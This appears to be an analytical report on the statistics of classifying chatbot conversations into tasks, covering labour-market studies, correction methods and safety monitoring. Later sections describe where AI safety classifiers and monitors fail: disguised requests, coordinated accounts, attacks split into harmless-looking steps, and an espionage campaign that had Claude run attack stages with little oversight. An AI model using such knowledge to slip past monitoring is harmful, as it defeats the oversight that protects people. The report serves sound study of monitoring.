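*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a wage study from the investment firm Apollo, relies much more heavily on Anthropic's data. It classifies occupations as highly exposed if they scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the highly exposed group after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate that the decline affects 5.8 million workers and amounts to a loss of $28 billion a year.

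Edlich and Slok say they measure what workers in an occupation are doing with AI, but the Claude data don't identify those workers. They also argue that, because chat classifiers overuse generic tasks, the scores are a "conservative lower bound" on adoption. That holds only if errors never raise scores, but every conversation assigned to the wrong task raises one occupation's count as it lowers another's, so some occupations could be above the 0.5 cutoff by mistake. Even if all the scores were too low, the wage estimate might not be, because it depends on which occupations end up in each group. Their case would be stronger if the wage result held with worker-survey data and with other cutoffs.

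*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses task labels to study how AI fits into a sequence of tasks. They theorize that AI is more useful when it can do several consecutive steps, because a person then has to check only the final result. They count an O*NET task as done by AI if Claude is used for it in Anthropic's data, and they use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. They don't distinguish automation from augmentation, because Anthropic assigns those labels without considering where a task comes in a workflow.

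As the theory predicts, tasks done by AI tended to be next to each other. Demirer and colleagues also compared similar tasks in different occupations, grouping them by detailed work activity (DWA). A task was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task immediately before or after it was too.

This comparison depends on how Claude classifies conversations that fit nearly identical tasks in several occupations. Claude has to pick one of the tasks, which is particularly difficult, and the others can then look as if people still do them without AI. Neighboring tasks in the same occupation may also have similar wording, so a classifier that spreads related conversations among them could make them look like a chain. Demirer and colleagues shuffled the order of the tasks and showed that the clustering is not random, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the classifier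 created it. They could test this by having a second classifier relabel the conversations and checking whether the same tasks still cluster.

### The government's exposure categories

In August 2026, BLS published categories that rate each occupation's relative exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* lists five sources. Two of them, Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and Microsoft's applicability scores, use chat data. The other three rate what AI could do in theory.

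BLS converted each source's scores to percentile ranks, then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two usage ranks. It used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into the four categories based on both medians. The median of two ranks is their average, so if misrouted conversations raise an occupation's rank in the Claude data by 20 percentile points, its combined usage rank rises by 10. The theoretical ratings limit the effect on the final category but can't remove it.

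BLS states that the usage measures do not directly show whether people in a given occupation used AI at work. It also warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, wages or adoption, and that the usage data may overrepresent early adopters of particular models.

In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the director of California's employment agency, the EDD, says it is working to combine AI-exposure measures with the state's employment data to monitor changes in the labor market. The combined data could help the agency decide which occupations to watch, but the agency would need to survey workers to learn whether people in those occupations use AI.

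## What misclassification does to shares, trends and regressions

Exposure scores and many employment studies start from task shares, so errors in the shares carry over to them. Wrong labels leave the shares intact only if every category gains as many conversations as it loses. The confusion matrix shows whether this happens. Let tᵢ be the true share of category i, and let Cᵢⱼ be the probability that the classifier gives a conversation from category i the label j. The dashboard's share for label j is then

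qⱼ = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ tᵢ

Across all categories, the reported shares are q = Cᵀt, where C is the confusion matrix and t is the vector of true shares. Each reported share is therefore a weighted sum of several true shares.

### An invented dashboard

Suppose a dashboard has only three categories, with these true shares and error rates.

| True category | True share | Labeled editing | Labeled report writing | Labeled other |
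|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Report writing | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Other | 75% | 4% | 0% | 96% |

The reported share for editing is

0.95 × 5 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.04 × 75 = 15.75 percent

The estimated share for editing is more than three times the true share, although the classifier labels 89 percent of all conversations correctly. The estimated share for report writing is 12.25 percent, so editing appears more common than report writing when it is actually a quarter as common.

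Because "other" is so large, its 4 percent error rate adds 3 percentage points to editing's share. Small categories, including rare harmful uses, are the most vulnerable to this kind of error. If an activity's true share is 0.1 percent and the classifier wrongly assigns that label to 0.1 percent of all other conversations, the reported share doubles.

Classifying more conversations doesn't correct this bias. With 1,000 conversations, the sampling margin of error on the 15.75 percent estimate is about 2.3 points. With a million, it is 0.07 points, but the estimate is still 10.75 points too high.

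### False trends

Now suppose people start using the chatbot for more reports. Report writing rises to 30 percent, "other" falls to 65 percent, and editing stays at 5 percent. Reported editing rises from 15.75 to 19.35 percent, because 40 percent of the additional report conversations get the editing label. A reader would think editing had grown by almost a quarter.

Switching to a better classifier can also create a false trend. If usage stays as it was in the table but the new model mislabels only 20 percent of report conversations as editing, reported editing falls to 11.75 percent, which is closer to the true share.

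Trends are more reliable when error rates stay the same and a category grows at the expense of one it is rarely confused with. If the true share of editing doubles from 5 to 10 percent and "other" falls to 70 percent, the reported share of editing rises by 4.55 points, close to the true 5. The reported share still understates relative growth, because it rises by only 29 percent while the true share doubles.

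A classifier's error rates can change even when the classifier stays the same, because different users may phrase their requests differently. In Microsoft's Copilot data, the number of user goals that make up 75 percent of activity rose from 20 to 28 over nine months in 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users probably caused this, because another analysis of Copilot data found that individual users' tasks became less varied over time. The new users may well have brought new tasks, but they may also have written requests that the classifier tends to spread across more categories. Hand-labeling conversations from the first and last months would show how much each contributed.

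### When rankings survive

Each mislabeled conversation lowers the count of its true category by one and raises the count of another by one, so it can change the gap between two categories by at most two conversations. The gap between two shares can therefore be off by no more than twice the classifier's overall error rate. In the invented example, the error rate is 11.25 percent, so misclassification can't reverse a true lead of more than 22.5 points. The true lead of report writing over editing is only 15 points, and the errors do reverse it.

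The judges in Anthropic's first study rejected 4.7 percent of top-level labels. If that is the true error rate, the gap between two top-level categories' shares can be off by up to 9.4 points. Misclassification could not then account for information technology's large lead, but it could account for creative work's lead of about 5 points over business. This bound is a worst case in which every error goes in the same direction, but calculating it requires only the overall error rate.

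### Running the equation backward

Anyone who knows the confusion matrix can recover the true shares by inverting it. In the example, only "other" conversations get the label "other", and 96 percent of them do, so their true share is 72 / 0.96 = 75 percent. Editing and report writing make up the remaining 25 percent. If editing's share is e, the 12.25 percent reported for report writing gives

0.05e + 0.60(25 − e) = 12.25

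and e is 5 percent.

Practitioners have used this method since at least the 1960s, according to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016). It is valid only if the error rates for each true category still match those in the matrix. Suppose the company switches to the better model but keeps correcting with the old matrix. The reported shares are now 11.75 percent for editing, 16.25 percent for report writing and 72 percent for "other", and the corrected share for editing is −2.3 percent.

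Small samples can also produce impossible shares, because the estimated matrix may be inconsistent with the reported shares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) proposes choosing, from the possible shares, those that make the observed labels most likely. This would avoid the negative share for editing but set it to zero, which is also wrong.

A simpler correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, treats one category against everything else. It uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the percentage of true editing conversations that get the editing label, and specificity is the percentage of all other conversations that don't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator by solving the two-category version of the equation above:

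true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 0.95. The classifier gives the editing label to 11 of the 95 percentage points that are not editing, so specificity is 0.884. The formula gives a share of 0.0417 / 0.834, or 5 percent.

The formula can fail because specificity is an average over all conversations that aren't editing, so it depends on what they are about. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this kind of correction works if the sizes of the classes change but the content within each class doesn't. When report writing rises to 30 percent, the content of "not editing" changes, so the formula with the old specificity gives 9.3 percent for editing, while the full matrix still gives 5 percent.

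The formula also becomes unstable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. If we treat one of Microsoft's annotators as correct, the rates in the earlier worked example imply a J of about 0.40 for a typical IWA. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any error in the reported share or the specificity by 2.5. A larger sample of conversations reduces only part of this uncertainty. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) shows that uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity estimates also contributes.

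Comparisons are riskier still, because error rates can differ between the groups being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. A company that corrects its chat and API shares with a single set of error rates could make the same mistake, so it needs hand-labeled examples from both.

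### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

Other methods don't require a confusion matrix. Economists have known for decades that a small hand-labeled sample can show how much measurement errors distort an estimate, so that researchers can adjust for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applies this idea to predictions from machine-learning models. The version for a share is

corrected share = λq + (h − λc)

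Here q is the classifier's share in the full data. In the hand-labeled sample, h is the share that people assign to the category, and c is the share that the classifier assigns to it. With λ = 1, the formula adds h − c to the dashboard's figure, q. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased. λ affects only the precision.

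Suppose people label 1,000 random conversations from the invented dashboard. They put 54 of them under editing, while the classifier puts 162 there.

| Method | Estimated editing share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, one million conversations | 15.75% | ±0.07 points |
| Human labels only | 5.4% | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 5.0% | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.3 | 5.3% | ±1.2 points |

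With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone, because this classifier's editing label adds more noise than information. The best λ in this example is about 0.3, which makes the 1,000 human labels as useful as about 1,330. That is a modest gain for classifying a million conversations.

In practice, researchers also have to estimate λ from the labeled sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make the result worse than using human labels alone if the sample is small and the classifier's labels correlate only weakly with the human ones. To avoid this with normally distributed data and n labels, the correlation has to be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.08 for 150 labels. The correlation is about 0.5 for editing in the example, but it may be too low for a rare category.

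Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to samples in which some conversations are more likely to be chosen than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected value:

y* = g + (R / p)(y − g)

The prediction g comes from a model trained on the hand-labeled examples. R is 1 if an expert labeled the conversation and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of choosing it for labeling, and y is the expert's label.

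In the example, only 30 percent of the conversations labeled editing are truly editing, so g is 0.30 for each of them. If the company has an expert check one in every 100, the other 99 keep the value 0.30. The one the expert checks gets 70.3 if it is editing and −29.7 if it is not. Neither of these values is meaningful for a single conversation, but over many conversations the average is correct, even if g is a poor prediction.

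The main requirement is that researchers know p, the probability that a conversation is selected for annotation, and that it is above zero for every conversation. Anthropic's annotators read only conversations with user feedback, and OpenAI's read only WildChat conversations, so neither company's check meets this requirement. To correct its shares with these labels, either company would have to assume that the classifier makes the same errors on the conversations its annotators couldn't read.

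### Why 150 labels cannot correct 332 categories

A confusion matrix for the 332 IWAs has 110,224 cells. If people label 150 conversations with one IWA each, at least 182 of the 332 rows will be empty, and most of the others will contain one or two conversations. Inverting this matrix requires assumptions about the missing data.

Prediction-powered inference does not require the matrix, but it still needs examples of each category. The average IWA has a share of 0.3 percent, so a random sample of 150 conversations will probably contain one example of it or none. With human labels alone, the margin of error for that share would be about 0.9 percentage points, three times the share. Adding a classifier as informative as the one in the example would reduce the margin only to about 0.8 points.

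False positives are just as hard to measure. If the classifier never wrongly assigns a particular IWA in 150 checks, its false-positive rate for that IWA could still be as high as 2 percent. A rate that high could account for the entire reported share of nearly any IWA.

Small samples can be enough for simpler questions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested corrections on descriptions of US congressional bills that trained annotators had sorted into 20 policy topics. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased with 250 hand-labeled bills, and results were similar with 125. But each analysis concerned a single topic, and an average topic covers 5 percent of the bills, about 17 times the share of an average IWA.

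*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct for the errors of an automated judge that had sorted 65,704 pairs into similar and not similar. In a sample of 164 hand-labeled pairs, the judge wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones similar, which is consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent. That uncertainty is tolerable if similar pairs are common, but it would be too large to estimate the size of a category with a share of 0.3 percent.

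A company with a limited budget can concentrate on its most common labels, and it can combine small categories before correcting them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs. To estimate editing's share in the example to within half a percentage point, the company would need about 7,300 human labels without the classifier and about 5,500 with it.

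### When people disagree about the true label

These methods move the shares toward the human labels, so they also carry over any errors in those labels. If the person checking the invented dashboard mistakes 20 percent of report conversations for editing, the corrected editing share will approach 9 percent instead of 5.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a correction for this case. Two people label a random sample of the data, and an expert decides the correct label for some of those items. The expert can review more of the items on which the two people disagreed, but must also review a random selection of those on which they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the two people's labels, then uses the corrected labels to adjust the classifier's results. In tests,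 its typical error was 10 to 17 percent lower than with the expert's labels alone, provided the two people's labels contained useful information.

Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that the expert procedure would assign. This gives the correction a clear target but doesn't show that the procedure measures what readers think it does. For example, the invented dashboard counts polishing a report as report writing. An expert told to label by activity might call much of it editing, so a share near 15 percent could be correct. Two experts using different rules could apply them perfectly and still disagree, so the company has to choose a rule and publish it.

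When the rule leaves several labels equally defensible, a conversation could be divided among those labels in proportion to how many annotators chose each. If half the annotators choose editing, the conversation adds half a conversation to the editing count. The correction formulas also work with fractions because they only average the labels.

Another option is to define editing as whatever a particular model calls editing when given a particular prompt, rather than look for a true label. Ludwig and colleagues concede that the results are then valid by definition. But experiments have shown how much the results can depend on the model and prompt, and every new model would change what "editing" means. Ludwig and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask whether they would trust any procedure for measuring the concept, such as careful reading by experts. If so, they should use it on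 a small sample. If not, they should measure the concept in several ways and examine where the results differ.

### Task shares in regressions

Economists use task shares to explain outcomes such as employment growth. If the error in measured use is random, it makes the estimated effect smaller:

estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + N)

If the variance of the error in measured use is a third of the variance of true use across occupations, the regression estimate is 75 percent of the true effect.

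In a nonlinear regression or one with several explanatory variables, even random classification errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can bias it in any direction. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call the belief that errors can only hide effects a widespread misconception. That belief does hold for a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable.

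Errors in task labels are unlikely to be random, because classifiers put conversations from many occupations into generic categories such as editing. In a hypothetical case, employment falls by 1 percentage point for every 10 points of true AI use, but the classifier assigns half of lawyers' use to editors.

| Occupation | Employment growth | True use | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 0% | 0 | 0 |
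| Editors | −2% | 20 | 40 |
| Lawyers | −4% | 40 | 20 |

A regression on measured use finds a fall of only 0.5 points for every 10 points of use, half the true effect.

The same kind of error can also produce a false effect. Suppose nurses and office clerks both have a true use of 20. Nurses' employment is stable, while clerks' employment falls by 3 percent because employers move the work abroad. If the classifier assigns half of nurses' use to clerks' tasks, measured use is 10 for nurses and 30 for clerks. Employment then appears to fall by 1.5 points for every 10 points of use, although the two groups use AI equally. Office work has declined for many reasons, so a classifier that overcounts office tasks can easily make AI appear to have caused the decline.

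When the label is the outcome, the bias depends on whether the errors are related to the explanatory variables. TeBlunthuis and colleagues give an example with 448,000 comments from news sites. A classifier of toxic language was right 92 percent of the time, but it too often labeled comments toxic if they mentioned race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic with the classifier's labels, but there was no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity with human labels.

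Ludwig and colleagues describe a simple remedy for linear regressions of this kind. Researchers calculate the classifier's error for each item in a hand-labeled sample, regress the errors on the same explanatory variables, and subtract the result from the original estimate.

Even small error rates matter in large datasets. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, simulated 25,000 observations in which 1.2 percent of the labels were wrong. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 5 percent of the time. The intervals had the right width but were centered on the wrong value, and more observations would narrow them without moving the center closer to the true effect.

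Battaglia and colleagues also tested a classifier that identifies job ads offering remote work, which had made 73 errors in 4,050 test ads. They used its labels for 1.27 million ads to estimate the relationship between remote work and advertised wages in each occupation. Correcting for false positives raised the average size of the estimates from 0.226 to 0.337. Only 17 percent of the uncorrected estimates fell within the corrected confidence intervals. This classifier assigned each ad one yes-or-no label and was far more accurate than any task classifier is known to be.

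Few researchers correct for misclassification. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used automated text classification and found that 85 percent reported accuracy measures, but only one corrected its results.

### Changing the classifier

A company that replaces its classifier can measure the effect by running the old and new versions on the same conversations. Suppose the invented company introduces the better model in February, when report writing also rises to 30 percent. The true share of editing is 5 percent in both months.

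| Reported editing share | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15.75% | 11.75% |
| February | 19.35% | 13.35% |

If the company publishes only the old classifier's figure for January and the new classifier's figure for February, editing appears to fall by 2.4 points. With all four figures, a reader can see that the new classifier gives a lower share for editing and that the share rises from January to February under both classifiers.

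The new classifier lowers the share by 4 points in January but by 6 in February, because February has more report conversations that the two versions can label differently. The company therefore can't measure the difference once and subtract it from every earlier month. It should run both versions for several months, or relabel the old conversations if it still has them. It should also publish how many conversations moved from each old label to each new one, which would show that most of the change came from report writing. Only human labels from both months would show that editing didn't change at all.

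Official statistics have had the same problem. In January 2021, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved its surveys to a new version of its occupation codes and assigned some people to the wrong occupation in doing so. ONS (2022) estimated the error from people who had kept the same job but moved to a different major group when the codes changed, after removing moves that the new codes required. ONS (2023) scheduled revised figures for 21 months of data for July 2023. A dashboard has no equivalent of people who keep the same job, so its operator has to arrange a comparison between the old and new models before retiring the old one.

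Lightcast's *Changes to UK SOC 2020 classification on UK job postings and profiles* describes another approach. When the company improved its job-ad classifier in 2025, it recoded all its past ads to keep the data consistent over time, and suggested that clients rerun their analyses. This removes the break between old and new data, but clients can see how much the update changed the figures only if they kept the old data.

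The claims a dashboard makes determine how much of this it needs. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic revisited its September 2025 findings and reported that use was still concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding. A finding that broad can hold even with a good deal of misclassification, but a change of one or two percentage points in a single task's share isn't reliable unless the company shows that both versions of the classifier find it in the same conversations.

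## Whether task categories work for safety monitoring

A safety team could use task labels to measure how much people use AI in sensitive fields such as biology, to notice unexpected patterns across many conversations, or to find particular harmful conversations and the accounts behind them. To measure use in a field, the team needs an accurate estimate of that field's share of conversations, but some individual labels can be wrong. To notice patterns, an analyst only needs similar conversations to be grouped together, and can drop a false lead after checking it. Finding particular conversations or accounts requires much greater accuracy, because each mistake means either missing an attacker or suspecting an innocent person.

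### The same task in lawful and harmful work

O*NET's categories don't record whether someone intends harm. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses. A request to look for weaknesses in a company's network fits this work whether or not the company agreed to the test.

Task categories have the same problem in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer of an unauthorized reseller who used Claude to write a grant application for studying how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or strengthening it. A classifier that labeled the conversation as microbiology research would be correct whichever purpose the research served.

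In another case, a safety classifier blocked a grant application for research on a different virus. Anthropic's investigators became more concerned because the work was to take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. But even an affiliation is weak evidence. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A topic label narrows the search much less than an affiliation does. If 2,000 conversations have a microbiology label and ten of them are harmful, flagging every conversation with that label would be wrong 99.5 percent of the time.

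Harmful work can also fall under tasks that a safety team would be unlikely to monitor. A Russia-based purchasing manager used Claude to write requests for quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers, partly to get around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. Users may also disguise what they want, in which case the label describes the task they pretend to need help with.

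Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge has beneficial and harmful uses. It argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, which rely on information about the person as well as the text.

### A taxonomy built for attacks

O*NET was not designed to detect threats, so a specialized taxonomy might do better. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of cyberattack techniques. They mapped the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and all 13,873 observations fit somewhere in the catalog.

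Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score. One espionage campaign used 30 techniques and scored 100, while several low-risk accounts used more techniques. The campaign's operators stood out because they had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack with little human direction, which ATT&CK has no category for.

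Some categories were more informative than others. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a compromised network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the scores are partly based on Anthropic's classifiers and Claude's judgments, so they are not an independent measure of danger. The sample also contains only banned accounts, so it can't show how often legitimate security professionals ask for help with the same techniques. A safety team would need to know that before treating any of these techniques as a warning sign.

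### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio, the Anthropic system that summarizes and groups conversations, can find patterns missing from any predefined list of tasks because it creates its categories from the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so even a perfect classifier checking them one at a time would have flagged nothing. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

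In a second case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In a third, unusual traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. These examples show that grouping conversations can expose coordinated abuse, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell from them how reliable the method is.

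Anthropic also uses Clio when it is particularly unsure what to expect. After releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had used this ability. It used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, Claude selected conversations about politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. Many of the groups were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Tamkin and colleagues give no figures for either period.

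In the election case, topic labels worked well as a first filter. They reduced the number of conversations to examine, and people then decided which ones broke the rules.

### Checking the safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues give more numbers for a third use of Clio, finding mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. On a scale of 1 to 5, Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the percentage of its conversations the classifiers had flagged.

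The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures shared about half of their variation across clusters. The researchers then looked for clusters where the two differed. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

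The remaining 69 percent may not all have been mistakes, because a cluster's title doesn't prove that every conversation in it broke the rules. A missed conversation also doesn't mean that Claude complied with the request.

Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. To check them, people rated 200 conversations, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of these conversations. This makes a high correlation easier to achieve, because separating flagged conversations from ordinary ones is enough to get much of the order right. The sample also probably contains few harmful conversations that the safety tools missed, which are the ones the comparison is supposed to find.

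Still, the comparison is a good use of imperfect categories. Engineers can learn what to fix from a cluster with many false alarms, even if some of its conversations belong in other clusters. A company could do the same with task labels by calculating how often its safety classifier flags each task and having people read samples from the tasks with surprising rates.

### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

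Individual harmful conversations are difficult to find mainly because they are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier detects 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 flagged conversations (1.8 percent) are harmful. A dashboard that used the flagged share as the misuse rate would show 0.51 percent, about 50 times the true rate of 0.01 percent.

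Trends in the number of flagged conversations would be just as misleading. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, the number flagged would rise by less than 2 percent, to about 5,180. A model update that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.6 percent would increase the number flagged by about 20 percent, even with no new misuse.

For half of the flagged conversations to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000. To show with reasonable confidence that a classifier is that accurate, the company would have to check about 33,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms. Companies have validated task labels on samples of 100 to 200 conversations, which is far too few.

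The classifier is still useful if people review the conversations it flags. At two minutes each, reading all 5,090 would take about 170 hours and could identify the 90 harmful ones. A reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one of the ten harmful conversations it missed.

Counting alerts by account also helps, because someone with harmful plans may return many times. If false alarms were random, a harmless user with 20 conversations would have only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of setting off three or more. But the clusters Tamkin and colleagues found show that false alarms are not random. A person who asks about Dungeons & Dragons every week might set off the classifier every week, so repeated alerts are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

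### What minimum counts hide

The minimum counts that protect privacy in public statistics are a problem for safety work, because the most important category may contain only three conversations. Anthropic therefore turns off Clio's minimum cluster sizes for safety work, and the step that removes clusters containing private information. A small number of authorized staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts.

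Even without a minimum, Clio needs many similar conversations to form a recognizable pattern. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behavior is absent. They also don't let Clio's clusters trigger automatic action against accounts, because the clusters could include innocent users.

The absence of dangerous tasks from a public dashboard is not evidence that nobody is attempting them. A category containing only harmful conversations may be too small to publish. In O*NET, such conversations would usually share a category with ordinary work, adding a tiny amount to a large share of harmless use.

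### What agents' tools can change

An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft, so its potential for harm depends heavily on which tools it has. Stein sorted 177,436 agent tools by O*NET task and also by direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

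Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools, and servers that mainly offer tools for this work had 90 percent of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent. Task labels alone could easily fail to show this change, because reading a code file and deleting one are both software work.

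The download figures, which cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, measure interest better than use. They count installations, and Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a file-management server only to read files therefore also adds to the share of action tools.

Stein estimated how serious an agent's actions could be using an O*NET survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein gave each tool the rating of the occupation linked to its task. Most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than expected from the overall pattern.

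An occupation's rating can be too high or too low for a particular tool. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support less consequential parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorizing prescriptions. Conversely, a tool that can delete a company's entire database would get only a medium rating if its task belonged to systems administrators.

Tools without a single purpose are even harder to rate. A tool that controls a web browser can book a meeting or download malware, and its task label can't show which. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads over the same period. Stein expects tool tracking to reveal less and less about what agents do in particular sectors if this continues.

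Classifying a tool by what it can do avoids some of these problems. In a trial project with UK financial authorities, Stein sorted servers by whether their tools could only show payment information, request a payment, or execute one. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator can use that figure without knowing users' occupations, though it still needs transaction data to learn how much money agents are moving.

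### Rating agents' actions for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how agents use their tools. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a score of 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A high autonomy score means the agent appears to be acting independently rather than following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

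Most actions had low risk scores, but the averages were higher for groups such as moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). These scores are closer to what a safety team needs than occupation labels are, because they reflect what could go wrong. They don't show intent, since a nurse and a data thief might retrieve the same record.

The highest-risk example Anthropic lists, with a risk score of 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many such cases were security evaluations, or tests of how an agent behaves, but the classifier can't distinguish a test from a real attack. Counting every high score as a dangerous event would therefore exaggerate the danger.

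Averages can hide a rare dangerous action. If a group has 99 actions with a risk score of 1 and one with a score of 10, its average is 1.09. Anthropic excludes groups with too few actions or customers, so an unusual dangerous use may not appear at all. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 percent, appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules kept researchers from reading the customer data the study describes. Claude had no detailed criteria for each score, so Anthropic advises using the scores to compare actions rather than as precise measurements.

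The check found an error that matters for safety. Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involved, but it sometimes classified actions as having a human involved when none was. The published figure, that 73 percent of actions had a human involved, is therefore an upper bound. The figure fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex, and real oversight of complex work could be even lower.

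Rating actions one at a time also misses how they fit together. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so each step in a sequence of individually harmless steps gets a low score. The espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues studied was so dangerous because of how the attackers chained the steps together.

### Investigating accounts

Companies' threat reports describe investigations that start from suspicious activity and focus on the people behind it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the person did and how, and try to identify them if the evidence allows. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led to an investigation of a Cambodia-based group.

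A task label can't show whether a user carried out a plan, but investigators can also look for evidence outside the chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports a case in which investigators used public sources to find online activity that matched some of the tactics a user had described.

Linking accounts can also reveal a purpose that task categories may not show. Anthropic found nine accounts associated with a group that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. A breakdown of the group's tasks might have looked like that of any small software business.

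However, threat reports are a poor measure of how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and that they are not typical. The number of cases also depends on how hard a company looks. Guru and colleagues report that the share of banned accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of their study, but say better detection may explain part of the increase.

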